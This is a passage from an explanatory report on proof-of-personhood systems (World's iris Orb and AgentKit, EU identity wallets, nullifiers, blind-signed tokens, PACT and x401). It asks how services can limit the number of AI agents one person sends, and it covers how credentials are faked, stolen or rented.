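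Only about 1.1 million of those 18 million people are in North America, according to a Wall Street Journal figure in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), so a ticket shop there that sold only to them would turn away almost everyone. In a July announcement carried by AAP (2026), an investor in World said that more than 39 million people had joined the network, but an Orb had verified fewer than half of them.

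### How false matches grow with the population

An iris check can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it mistakes an honest newcomer for someone already enrolled and refuses them. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone who has already enrolled and issues them a second credential. False matches become more common as the database grows, because each newcomer's code has more chances to resemble somebody else's.

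WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older World white paper, gives error rates for a leading algorithm made by the company NEC, based on NIST tests. For one eye, the chance of a false match is p = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million, per comparison. If the database holds N people, the chance of wrongly refusing the next one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the system requires both eyes to match the same enrolled person, and errors in the two eyes are independent, p² replaces p. The results are very different:

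| People in the database | Chance of refusing the next honest person, one eye | The same, both eyes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 18 million | 16% | 1 in 560 million |
| 100 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | More than 99.9% | 1 in 10 million |
| 8 billion | Practically 100% | 1 in 1.25 million |

The first mistake comes much earlier than the table might suggest. N people form about N²/2 pairs, and any pair can match falsely. Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023) compares this to the chance that two people at a party share a birthday. A false match somewhere in the database becomes more likely than not when

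N ≈ √(1.386 / p)

That happens at about 11,800 people with one eye and about 118 million with both. Enrolling 8 billion people using both eyes would produce about 3,200 wrongful refusals in total. World's white paper also concludes that a global system must require both eyes to match.

Requiring both eyes to match an earlier record makes it easier to enrol twice. NEC's algorithm fails to recognise a returning eye 4.5% of the time. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the chance that at least one eye fails is 1 − 0.955², or 8.8%, so about one in eleven people who tried to enrol twice would succeed. This share doesn't grow with the database, because each of them has only one earlier record to avoid matching. World reported that its algorithm came close to a failure rate of 0.014% per eye, which would let through about one in 3,600. Both estimates are approximate, because a poor photograph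 may affect both eyes at once.

An issuer can also change how similar two codes must be to count as a match. In NIST's tests, reported by Daugman, one comparison in 25,000 was a false match when matching codes could differ in up to 36% of their bits. With a limit of 30%, the rate fell to about one in 2 billion. According to Daugman, a stricter threshold can reduce false matches by a factor of at least 10,000 while less than doubling the number of missed duplicates. This trade-off makes irises unusually suitable for counting large populations.

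The errors are more common in some groups than in others. Irises of people of Sub-Saharan African descent tend to have a coarser texture, which leaves less random detail to tell them apart. Daugman estimates that, for one eye at a strict threshold, a false match becomes likely among 16 million people in the groups with the least detail and among 278 million in those with the most. A single threshold would therefore wrongly refuse people in some groups more often. People whose eyes can't produce a usable scan would need another way to enrol.

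Faces are much worse for counting people. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, which Daugman considers a good benchmark, a false match is likely in a group of 38 people. Face recognition also fails to tell identical twins apart, and about 1% of people have an identical twin. World has added a face-based "Selfie Check", according to Biometric Update. A selfie may be good evidence that a living person is present, but a service that limits purchases per person should check whether the buyer's World ID comes from an Orb.

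### Using the state's count

Governments have often counted people already. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents at least one digital identity wallet, free for individuals. The wallet holds person identification data (PID), a state-issued record that must be unique within that member state. According to a European Commission discussion paper cited by Porcelli, proof of holding a PID would be enough to indicate a human user, provided that a rate limit prevents re-use.

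The ticket shop would have to register before it could ask a wallet for that proof, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. The presentation protocol already lets a wallet prove that it holds a PID without disclosing the person's name or other details. But the signed record is recognisable, so two sites that received it could tell that they had the same visitor. A wallet can prevent this by using a fresh copy each time, though a site that worked with the issuer could still identify the holder.

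A zero-knowledge proof with a separate pseudonym for each site would solve this, but Porcelli found in October 2026 that the components weren't ready to deploy. Porcelli's token design gets around the registration rule because only the issuer has to register. But its limit per person won't hold until wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at that issuer.

The EU's age-verification system is closer to general use. A provider checks the user's credential and issues a batch of anonymous statements that the user is over a certain age. Sites don't have to register to accept them. In April 2026, the Commission urged member states to make the system available by the end of the year. The system doesn't limit how many accounts one person can open, but it shows that EU authorities accept anonymous proofs derived from a wallet.

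State records can lead to some people being counted twice and others being left out. Because a PID is unique only within one member state, a person who qualifies in two countries might hold two. A concert in Paris may attract fans from Morocco or the United States who have no PID. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential based on state documents.

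Issuers outside the EU could use electronic passports, whose chips contain signed data that software can check. These data are much harder to fake than the photo of a driving licence that many American services request. Where no reliable register exists, a state may turn to biometrics. India did so for its national ID programme, Aadhaar, because people had a financial reason to enrol twice. Daugman notes that the programme compared each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, across 1.4 billion people.

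### People who vouch for each other

A community can also rely on its members' knowledge of each other instead of a central register. It usually starts with a few people it has verified in some other way. They vouch for people they know, who can then vouch for others. Someone with few connections in the community has trouble getting in.

Douceur showed that letting identities vouch for each other is unsafe, so designers of systems that rely on vouching add an assumption. They assume that a tout can invent a thousand people and have them all vouch for each other, but will find it much harder to persuade real members to vouch for them. The invented people would therefore form a large cluster with few links to everyone else. SybilGuard, an early system of this kind, looks for that pattern and limits how many identities it accepts across those links. The protection weakens if real members vouch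 carelessly or for money.

Vouching is better at showing that someone exists than at showing that they have enrolled only once. Maya could ask her colleagues to vouch for one account and her climbing club for another. Both groups would be telling the truth, and neither would know about the other account. Adler and colleagues suggest that the most fraud-resistant versions may add biometrics, for example by privately comparing profile pictures. That would reduce duplicates but require the sensitive data that members may have joined to avoid sharing.

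These communities have stayed small. Proof of Humanity, in which existing members vouch for newcomers, had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues. For the ticket shop, vouching would work better as an extra option for people without documents than as the main check.

### Everyone at the same time

Another approach, the "pseudonym party", tries to meet Douceur's requirement that everyone be tested at the same moment. People gather in person at a fixed time, and each receives one credential before leaving, without having to give a name or a fingerprint. If several cities hold their gatherings at the same time, nobody can attend two.

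Someone still has to make sure that each person receives only one credential and that the organisers don't keep extras for themselves. The gatherings also have to be repeated, or newcomers could never join and old credentials would never expire. Night-shift workers, carers, people with disabilities and anyone who lives far from a venue could easily miss one, so this method is difficult to run for a whole country.

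Idena moved the gathering online by having its members take tests at the same time, on the assumption that one person couldn't take several at once. It had several thousand members in April 2022, and some of them rented out their accounts. Unlike an in-person gathering, an online test also needs questions that software can't answer. Now that AI models can solve most interactive CAPTCHAs, one operator could run a thousand test-takers in parallel, and whoever had the most computing power would have the advantage, as Douceur's proof implies.

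### Regulators and World

Unlike a password, an iris can't be replaced after a leak. World says that neither it nor Tools for Humanity has access to the images, and that three outside organisations hold the encrypted pieces of the codes. In a statement in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World adds that technical and contractual barriers prevent these organisations from sharing the data with each other. Forrester reports that privacy advocates still find the rules on using the data unclear.

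The design makes theft from a single organisation much less dangerous. But if enough of the organisations pooled their pieces, they could rebuild the codes, so users still have to trust that they won't. Users also have to trust the Orb. World has published the device's schematics, but Adler and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully prove that a particular device has no hidden functions.

Regulators have challenged how World handles data and whom it enrols. In April 2024 the project faced a possible $1 million fine in Argentina, Biometric Update reported. By that May, authorities had also accused it of collecting biometrics without properly checking ages. World then moved its iris codes to a multi-party system and deleted the old system and any codes in it, according to Biometric Update. But in December 2024 a German regulator found that World did not comply with the GDPR, the EU's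 data protection law, Biometric Update reported. Some other governments restricted World's data collection and later lifted the restrictions, according to Adler and colleagues.

The right to have personal data deleted is especially hard to grant in a system that counts people. If Maya had her iris code completely erased, she could return to an Orb the next day and enrol as a new person. To recognise her, World would have to keep some of her data. Adler and colleagues list a "right to be forgotten" among the possible protections for users, but an issuer that offers it needs some way to stop repeated enrolment, such as a waiting period that outlasts the old credential.

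Critics also object to how World recruits people. Biometric Update reports that World has offered its WLD cryptocurrency to people who agree to an iris scan. The payments help explain how World reached millions of people, but they also raise doubts about whether someone short of money consents freely. The ticket shop also has a practical reason for caution, since a person who enrolled only for the payment may not care much what happens to the credential afterwards.

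### The power to refuse

Whoever issues credentials can refuse them. A government could deny them to dissidents, and a company could decide which services may accept its credentials. Being without a credential does more harm as more services require one. Adler and colleagues also warn that people may speak less freely if they fear that a credential could reveal their identity, even when the cryptography prevents it.

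According to WorldDAO, World's contributors concluded that only biometrics could meet all their requirements for a global system. Biometrics may be a reasonable way to prevent duplicates, but this conclusion comes from people building such a system, and it doesn't settle who should run one. Adler and colleagues propose remedies including independent audits, public oversight and a choice of issuers. Audits and oversight can reveal abuse, but someone refused by one issuer needs another that will accept them.

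Limits on where services may demand credentials would help too. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks can't make Aadhaar details compulsory for opening an account. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials are less likely to exclude people if services require them only for extra features. The ticket shop could require them for fast online sales and keep some seats for its box office, where people can buy without one.

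## Passing proof of personhood to an agent and limiting how many it covers

Maya's phone can prove that she is a real person whom an issuer has counted once. Her ticket agent has no irises or identity card to check, so it has to carry something derived from her proof. But agents are easy to copy, and if one proof can cover any number of them, the ticket shop still can't enforce its limit of four seats.

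Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, shows how far agents can outnumber people. In early 2026 it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the records listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Moltbook didn't limit how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could add millions. People could also post under an agent's name themselves.

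The ratio comes from the site's own records, so it is good evidence about accounts but weaker evidence about people, because one person may have held several owner accounts. It is also an average, so a few owners may have run most of the agents. Checking that each agent had a human owner would not have helped much, because all 1.5 million could have passed and an owner with 88 agents would still have had 88 votes.

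### Nullifiers: one code per person at each service

A nullifier lets a service count people without knowing who they are. Suppose Maya's phone holds a secret number, s, that belongs to her personhood credential. When she deals with a service, the phone computes

n = F(s, service, period)

Here n is the nullifier, "service" is the service's name, and "period" is the time over which the limit applies, such as a month. F always gives the same result for the same inputs. In practice, nobody can work out the secret s from n, or tell whether nullifiers at two services came from the same secret.

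A toy version of F needs only a calculator. Give the ticket shop the number 5 and a hotel the number 7, and ignore the period. To get a nullifier, raise the service's number to the power of the secret, divide by 23 and keep the remainder. Maya's secret is 6 and the tout's is 9:

| | Ticket shop | Hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | 5⁶ = 15,625, remainder **8** | 7⁶ = 117,649, remainder **4** |
| The tout | 5⁹ = 1,953,125, remainder **11** | 7⁹ = 40,353,607, remainder **15** |

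If the tout sends thirty agents, the shop gets the code 11 from all of them and can stop selling after four seats. The hotel gets the code 15 for the same tout. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too long for that.

The tout could still make up a new code for each agent. To prevent this, the phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret belonging to a credential on the issuer's list, and that the code is the output of F for that secret, this shop and this period. The shop can check the proof without learning the secret or which credential it belongs to. The proof should also cover a fresh challenge from the shop, so that nobody can reuse it for a different challenge.

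The inputs to F determine what the shop can limit. If "period" is a month, the shop can limit each person to four seats a month. If it is a day, the tout can buy four more seats every day. If the phone uses the name of the show instead of a period, the limit is four seats per person for each show.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) derives the nullifier only from a secret and the period, leaving out the site's name. Porcelli objects that such a nullifier either lets sites recognise the same person across the web or limits that person to one site per period. Adding the site's name, as Porcelli proposes for a later version of the Clear Human Web, avoids both problems.

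The secret should stay on Maya's phone, and her agent should carry something more limited. An agent that had the secret could compute her nullifier for every service, and so could anyone who took over the agent.

### AgentKit

World's AgentKit gives each agent its own key and links that key to a verified person. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* covers the beta launch, which took place in March 2026. Exa's *World AgentKit* documents how it works at Exa, a search service that agents can call. For Maya, the process would go like this:

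1. Maya, who already has a World ID from an iris scan, enters the address of her agent's wallet in a registration tool. World's app asks her to approve.
2. The tool adds the wallet to AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain, which links it to an anonymous code for Maya called a humanId.
3. The agent sends Exa a search request without paying. Exa replies that payment is required, but includes a challenge that the agent can answer instead.
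4. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key and sends the request again.
5. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet's humanId in AgentBook, and checks how many free requests that person has left.

Exa gives each person 100 free searches and 100 free requests for page contents a month, shared by all their registered agents. A tout with thirty registered agents would get 100 free searches, not 3,000. After that, the agents pay for each request through x402, a standard that lets software pay for individual web requests. Unregistered agents, which lack proof of a human, can still use Exa but pay from the first request.

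The humanId serves as a nullifier, but AgentBook gives every service the same one. Two services that compare records can therefore tell that they share a customer, though not who the customer is. This gives people less privacy than a separate code for each service would. Someone who runs a shopping agent and a medical agent, for example, may not want anyone to connect the two.

AgentKit doesn't automatically limit how many agents one person can send. Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, a set of instructions for agents, describes three modes a service can choose from. In "free" mode, human-backed agents never pay. In "discount" mode, they get a percentage off. In "free-trial" mode, they get a fixed number of free requests, which according to the instructions is per human, not per agent. A ticket shop that chose "free" mode for access to its sale would let in all thousand agents sent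 by a single tout.

The service also has to keep the count itself. AgentLair (2026), which lets agents send email, gives each person three free messages and records how many they have used under their humanId. The count is in a Cloudflare database whose copies can take a while to sync, so a person whose agents all send email at once might get an extra message or two. That hardly matters for email, but the ticket shop would have to guard against simultaneous orders, as it does when it checks the limit in a delegation credential.

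World has tried a per-person limit similar to the ticket shop's. According to Unchained, it offered 500 hats to agents with verified owners, at one hat per person regardless of how many agents that person ran. The agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and completed the orders. Buyers in the US, Germany, Japan and the UK took all 500. This was an easy test, since a promotional hat is worth much less to a tout than a good concert seat.

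### Tokens signed blind

Maya could instead give her agent single-use tokens, each good for one visit to a site. An issuer that has verified that she is a person would sign a fixed number of them. If the issuer saw the tokens when signing them, it could later ask the shop which ones it had received and work out where Maya had been. A blind signature, which David Chaum devised for digital payments in the early 1980s, prevents this by letting the issuer sign the tokens without seeing them.

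In the version that Porcelli uses, the issuer publishes two numbers, m and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by m, gives back the original number. Then:

1. The agent picks a random token t and another random number r. It sends the issuer t × rᵉ, which hides t.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals tᵈ × r.
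3. The agent divides by r. This leaves tᵈ, the issuer's signature on t.
4. The shop raises the signature to the power e and checks that it gets t.

For example, suppose m = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the agent picks t = 5 and r = 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543 and returns the remainder from dividing that by 33, which is 28. The agent divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. It presents the token 5 and the signature 14 to the shop, which confirms that 14³ = 2,744 also leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the shop has seen only 5 and 14. They can't link the token to the signing request by sharing these numbers, because a different r would have disguised a different token as 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

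Privacy Pass, the standard that Porcelli builds on, began in 2018 as a way to spare Tor users repeated CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla (2026). Apple has used it since 2022 to let people with Apple devices skip such challenges, but the tokens Apple uses verify only the device.

A token can also carry restrictions that the issuer never sees. Cryptography Engineering (2026) gives the example of a token that works only on the New York Times website on one day. The user picks the restriction before the issuer signs, and nobody can change it afterwards. Maya could give her agent a token that works only at tickets.example on the day of the sale, so it would be of little use to a thief.

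This privacy prevents the shop from counting people by their tokens, because two tokens from the same person look as unrelated as tokens from two strangers. The shop has to rely on the issuer to limit how many tokens each person gets.

### The Clear Human Web and its limit

Porcelli's Clear Human Web bases that limit on a state-issued identity record. Once per period, Maya's browser asks an issuer for tokens. Her EU wallet shows the issuer that she holds such a record and supplies a pseudonym, and the issuer blind-signs a fixed quota of tokens for that pseudonym. When the browser, or an agent using it, visits a participating site, the site lists the issuers it accepts. The browser sends a token, and the site checks that it hasn't received that token before and starts a session. The agent can then fetch pages without using more tokens, up to a speed that the site sets. At the end of the period,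 the issuer changes its signing key, and unused tokens stop working.

These rules put a ceiling on how much one person's agents can do at one site:

- Every session costs one token that the site has not seen before.
- The site accepts tokens only from the issuers on its list.
- Each issuer signs no more than its quota for each pseudonym in each period. Call the quotas k₁, k₂ and so on.

If N is the number of sessions that one person can open at the site in one period, then

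N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + …

If the site allows R pages a minute and ends each session after T minutes, the person's agents can fetch at most N × R × T pages.

Suppose a site accepts tokens from two issuers, with quotas of 20 and 30 per person. One person can then open at most 50 sessions there. If each session allows 60 pages a minute for 30 minutes, or 1,800 pages, that person can load at most 90,000 pages. The limit is the same whether the person runs one agent or a thousand, because all the agents draw on the same tokens.

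A limit of 90,000 pages could help a large archive that wants to stop mass copying, but it would not help the ticket shop. The shop can't tell which sessions belong to the same person, so a rule of four seats per session would let one buyer take 200 seats. The issuers can't cut their quotas to one token each, because Maya has to use the same supply of tokens for every site she visits. A browser could reuse a token at a second site, but the two sites could then tell that they had the same visitor. Porcelli's eventual design solves this by giving each person one pseudonym per site, which would act as a nullifier, but wallets can't yet produce these pseudonyms.

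Today's wallets also don't restrict a person to one pseudonym at each issuer, so the limit applies per pseudonym rather than per person. Current plans for EU wallets require them to let users hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete old ones. A tout who created ten pseudonyms at each of the two issuers could open 500 sessions and fetch 900,000 pages with a few more taps on a phone. An issuer could instead count the underlying identity records, but only if it can recognise the same record each time. Wallets that protect privacy by showing a fresh copy every time would prevent this.

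The limit also depends on honest issuers. An issuer that signs tokens without checking anybody breaks the limit at every site that accepts its tokens, until whoever maintains the list of issuers removes its key. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain that list.

Misbehaviour is hard to punish in this design because the site can see what an agent does but can't tell whose it is, and the issuer, which knows the pseudonym, never learns about the visit. If Maya's agent floods the shop with requests, the shop can end the session, but the agent can open another with its next token.

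### PACT and MoLE: relying on an account

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) handle punishment better and need no identity document. Tarre (2026) reports in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* that Cloudflare is developing the design with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge. PACT starts from something a user already has and an attacker would struggle to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a long-held account or a verified phone number.

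Mozilla gives the example of a VPN, a paid service that hides its users' network addresses. If Maya subscribed to one, PACT would work like this:

1. The VPN company gives her browser some anonymous tokens, called endorsements.
2. When she first visits the ticket shop, her browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from the shop. The shop learns that one of the companies it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one.
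3. The credential contains a hidden balance. On each visit, the shop checks that the balance is high enough and returns an updated credential. It can raise or lower the balance without seeing it.

If Maya's agent behaves badly, the shop can lower the balance or refuse to return the credential. Maya then has worse access too, even though the shop doesn't know who she is. Several sites can share one credential system, so bad behaviour at one reduces access at all of them.

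PACT is based on protocols called MoLE, which explicitly cover agents that act for a user (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*). The agent presents the user's credential, and the site can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is visiting. Alternatively, the company that runs the agents could vouch for them itself. Sites could then treat agents differently from people, but the company's endorsement would not show that a person was behind any particular agent. The MoLE documents are early drafts, and the IETF has so far set up a mailing list to discuss them but no working group.

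PACT counts accounts and subscriptions, and one person can have many. Mozilla considers it a strength that a subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs anyone else, while Porcelli lists this as a weakness. Who is right depends on what the site is protecting. At $5 each, thirty subscriptions cost $150 a month. That is a serious expense for a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message and needs thousands of accounts, but a ticket tout can recover it by reselling a few good seats.

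The privacy protection makes this worse because the shop can't see who vouched for a visitor, so it can't give a paid subscription more weight than a free account. Mozilla acknowledges that a site has to set everyone's starting access at the level it would give to the weakest source it accepts. Good behaviour can raise a visitor's balance later, which suits a news site with regular readers but is too slow for a concert that sells out in ten minutes.

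MoLE can also work with existing digital documents, such as a driving licence stored on a phone. The holder proves possession of a valid document from one of several accepted issuers, without revealing which one issued it. But Schlesinger and colleagues warn that unless the issuer takes part in MoLE, nothing limits how many endorsements one person can get. The nullifier is tied to a credential, so a person with several credentials can have several nullifiers.

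### x401: asking the wallet each time

With x401, the agent carries no personhood token in advance, and the site asks for proof when it needs it. Proof's *Introducing x401* presents it as an open protocol that adds identity checks to ordinary web requests. If the shop used it, an order would proceed as follows:

1. The agent asks for four seats.
2. The shop replies with a request that specifies the credential it needs.
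3. The agent passes this request, unaltered, to Maya's wallet.
4. The wallet returns a result intended for this shop, and the agent attaches it to the order.

Buchner and Agarwal's *x401* lists personhood as something a site can ask for, along with residency, membership and professional accreditation. The protocol itself doesn't count people, so whether the shop can enforce its limit depends on the credential. It can if the credential produces a nullifier. If the credential is an ordinary identity document, the shop can recognise it when it is used again, but so can other sites, and in the EU the shop would have to register first. Proof plans to submit x401 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

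| Design | What the agent presents | What the limit applies to | Can sites tell that they share a visitor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentKit | A signature from a registered wallet | A World ID | Yes, by comparing humanIds |
| Clear Human Web | Blind-signed tokens | A wallet pseudonym at each issuer | Not from the tokens, unless the browser reuses one |
| PACT and MoLE | A credential with a hidden balance | An endorsement based on an account, subscription or phone number | Not from the credential |
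| x401 | A result from the user's wallet | Whatever the chosen credential supports | Depends on the credential |

The ticket shop needs a firm limit per person, and AgentKit is the only one of the four designs that has provided one in an actual sale. But it works only for people whose irises World has scanned, and it lets services link a person's agents to each other. A site that mainly wants to slow mass copying could use PACT once it is available, without requiring anyone to enrol for a new identity.

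### Which task, and is anyone still watching?

Proof of personhood doesn't show what the person asked for. If the ticket shop used AgentKit, this is roughly what Maya's agent would sign:

```
tickets.example wants you to sign in with your Ethereum account:
0x7c2e...91fa

Verify your agent is backed by a real human

URI: https://tickets.example/orders
Version: 1
Chain ID: 480
Nonce: k3v9...
Issued At: 2026-12-05T12:00:00Z
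Expiration Time: 2026-12-05T12:05:00Z
```

The message doesn't mention seats, a show or a price, so the same signature would accompany an order for four seats or 40. Maya approved the wallet when she registered it, perhaps months ago, and the agent has signed everything since, including this message. The count can stop her agents from buying more than four seats in total, but it can't show that she wanted to buy any.

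The shop can get evidence of the task from a delegation credential. The credential should specify the wallet that AgentBook lists, to make sure that both pieces of evidence concern the same agent. A credential with Maya's name on it would undo the anonymity of the humanId, but the issuer could identify her by a pseudonym instead.

With a nullifier, the shop could also put the order, such as "four seats, Friday, $240", into the challenge. The proof from Maya's phone would then be valid only for that order. This would be good evidence of consent if the phone showed her the order and waited for her approval, but not if it answered challenges automatically. The same applies to x401, which sends the shop's request to a wallet and so gives Maya a chance to see it. But the shop can also issue a short-lived token so the agent doesn't have to ask the wallet again.

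Continuing supervision is harder to establish. Under Worldcoin's instructions, an agent's wallet needs to be registered only once, so a valid signature shows that a verified person approved the wallet at some point and that somebody or something still has its key. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes an integration that gives human-backed agents a remote browser that bot-protection companies recognise. Browserbase checks the proof only when a session starts, so the session would keep its verified status even if Maya closed her laptop and went on holiday.

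The Clear Human Web has a partial remedy, because its tokens expire and the agent can't get more without the wallet. If the wallet asked the owner to approve each new batch, an agent whose owner had forgotten it would run out of tokens at the end of the period.

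## Faked, stolen and rented credentials

A limit of four seats per person works only if each credential belongs to a real person who uses it for themselves. A tout could get more seats by enrolling people who don't exist, stealing Maya's credential, or renting it from her. In each case, the ticket shop would see a valid credential. Only the issuer can prevent fake enrolments. Maya can report a theft once she notices it, but if she has rented out her credential, she has good reason to keep quiet.

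### Fooling the issuer

An issuer that enrols people online usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Its software then checks that the document looks real, that the faces match, and that a living person is in front of the camera.

An image generator can imitate anything visible in a photo of a document. Adler and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the news site 404 Media into an underground site that produced fake IDs with "neural networks". They also cite 404 Media's report that an identity-checking service for TikTok, Uber and X had exposed driving licences. Such a leak can give criminals images of genuine documents, which may match official records because they belong to real people. An electronic passport's signed chip is hard to forge, but the passport may belong to someone else, so the issuer still has to check the person's face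 against it.

An attacker can try to fool the face check by holding up a photo, a mask or a screen playing a deepfake, an AI-generated video of a person. Liveness software looks for signs of these, such as a flat surface or the glare of a screen, or asks the applicant to turn their head. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds synthetic video into the software in place of the camera's picture. There is no mask or screen to detect, so the issuer needs evidence that the video came from a real camera on a phone nobody has tampered with. A certificate for resisting fakes held up to the camera, like the one Shufti has, is little evidence that the software can resist injected video.

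World scans people with its own device, the Orb, to avoid relying on applicants' phones. WorldDAO's *World ID*, a copy of an early World white paper, says the Orb has cameras for several kinds of light and runs its liveness software on the device. The paper claims "a high degree of accuracy" in telling people from fakes but gives no error rate, and it acknowledges that no such hardware is perfectly secure. A hacked Orb could create credentials for people who don't exist. If that happens, World plans to reject all credentials from that device and let the people affected enrol again at another. If World did this on the morning of a sale, some of the shop's real customers would lose access.

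### How to read a liveness test

A test of a liveness check should give two error rates: the share of attacks that the check accepts and the share of real people that it rejects. Neither means much alone, because a check that rejected everyone would stop every attack. Suppose a check accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 2% of real people. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from any test.) If *a* is the share of attacks that the check accepts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

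P = 1 − (1 − a)^n

An attacker has a 3% chance of getting in with three attempts and a 63% chance with 100. The real risk is probably higher, because an attacker who finds a fake that works can reuse the method. Issuers should therefore limit attempts per document and per device.

Now suppose that 100,000 real people and 1,000 fake ones each apply once. The check accepts 10 fakes and rejects the other 990, along with 2,000 real people, so about two-thirds of the rejected applicants are real. They need another way to enrol, such as visiting an office, and the alternative has to be at least as hard to fool as the check it replaces.

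Vendors' own figures deserve less weight than an independent laboratory's, because a vendor can choose which attacks to test and which results to publish. Even an independent result applies only to the attacks, phones and software version tested. Deepfakes improve quickly, so a two-year-old result is weak evidence about today's attacks. A buyer should ask whether the laboratory tried injected video, and whether the check rejected some groups of people, or owners of cheap phones, more often than others.

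### Someone else has the phone

Maya has already enrolled honestly, so a thief can use her credential without fooling the issuer by getting her key, her phone or whatever she would use to recover them. Trail of Bits' *Account Takeover Recommended Practices* (2025), written for cryptocurrency exchanges, describes the many intertwined protections needed to prevent account takeover, including two-factor login, secure devices and awareness of SIM swaps. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, then receives any login codes sent by text. If Maya could recover her personhood credential with a texted code, the credential would be no safer than her phone number, however well her phone protected the key.

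Device binding keeps the private key in the phone's security chip, which can sign messages but doesn't release the key. A thief who copies the phone's files can't use the credential on another device. Device binding doesn't help if the thief has the unlocked phone, or if a program on the phone, such as Maya's own agent, can use the chip to sign.

Requiring a fingerprint or face scan before every signature closes most of this gap, but a thief who knows the passcode may be able to add their own fingerprint or face. Comparing a new scan with the person who enrolled is a stronger check. In the design that WorldDAO describes, the Orb sends Maya's phone an encrypted record of her face, and the phone later compares a selfie with it. Face matching works much better for this than for counting a population, because the phone compares the thief with only one person.

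World began piloting this check, called Face Auth, in September 2024, as Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. According to ForkLog, one use of World's 2026 upgrade compares the Orb verification, a live selfie and a current frame of video. The weakness of a selfie check is that it runs on a phone the thief may control. WorldDAO concedes that nobody can be sure such a phone is running the right software or that its camera picture is genuine, and recommends face checks only where the stakes are lower. For more certainty, the holder can return to an Orb for an iris check, which WorldDAO compares to visiting a bank or a notary, though few people would make that trip to buy concert tickets.

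A victim also needs a way to get the credential back. World planned for the person to return to an Orb, which would reissue the World ID. But the new ID may come with new nullifiers, so someone who had already bought four seats could report a loss and buy four more. For votes, WorldDAO suggests accepting only people whose latest recovery came before voting began. The shop could likewise accept only recoveries made before it announced the sale, and send recent victims of theft to the box office.

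Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* reports that the 2026 version lets one account have several keys, so a World ID no longer depends on a single device. Losing a phone should matter less as a result, but a thief has more devices to target.

Anonymity makes theft harder to discover. A bank that notices a strange payment can phone the customer, but a shop that knows Maya only by a nullifier cannot contact her. In Porcelli's token design, a thief uses up part of the victim's quota, so Maya might first suspect something when her tokens run out early. Even if she then stopped the issuer from signing more, any tokens the thief already held would work until the period ended.

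### When the holder agrees

Suppose the tout pays Maya $20 to approve an agent that buys seats for the tout. She approves it exactly as she would approve her own agent. The key is on her phone, the face in the selfie is hers, and she has knowingly granted the authority. No cryptographic check can distinguish this from honest delegation, because her private arrangement with the tout doesn't appear in anything they send to the shop.

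Requiring a fresh biometric match doesn't solve this, since Maya is willing to look into the camera. But it means the tout has to keep paying her, or at least keep her cooperating, rather than buy her credential once.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, November 2020) warned that an attacker could use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to hire as many people as needed, who would pass the personhood tests and follow the attacker's instructions. It named Idena, the network whose members all took tests at the same time, as a possible target. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for pay or found others to do so.

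### Idena's hidden pools

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, members had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. During those years the puzzles kept bots out, and the paper estimates that hardly anyone could pass for more than two accounts at once. Members who passed earned tokens they could exchange for money.

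Idena also had a defence against the sale of accounts. It locked 20% of each account's rewards, and anyone with the private key could withdraw that share, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing.

Operators got around this by paying people to take the tests. Some gave participants a modified version of Idena's software that hid the private key, so the operator controlled the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes' work. The researchers estimate median hourly wages of $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. At those wages, an operator would have paid a participant $0.55 or $0.18 for 15 minutes and kept more than $13. But rewards sometimes fell as low as $1.60, and nobody outside the pools knows what most participants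 earned.

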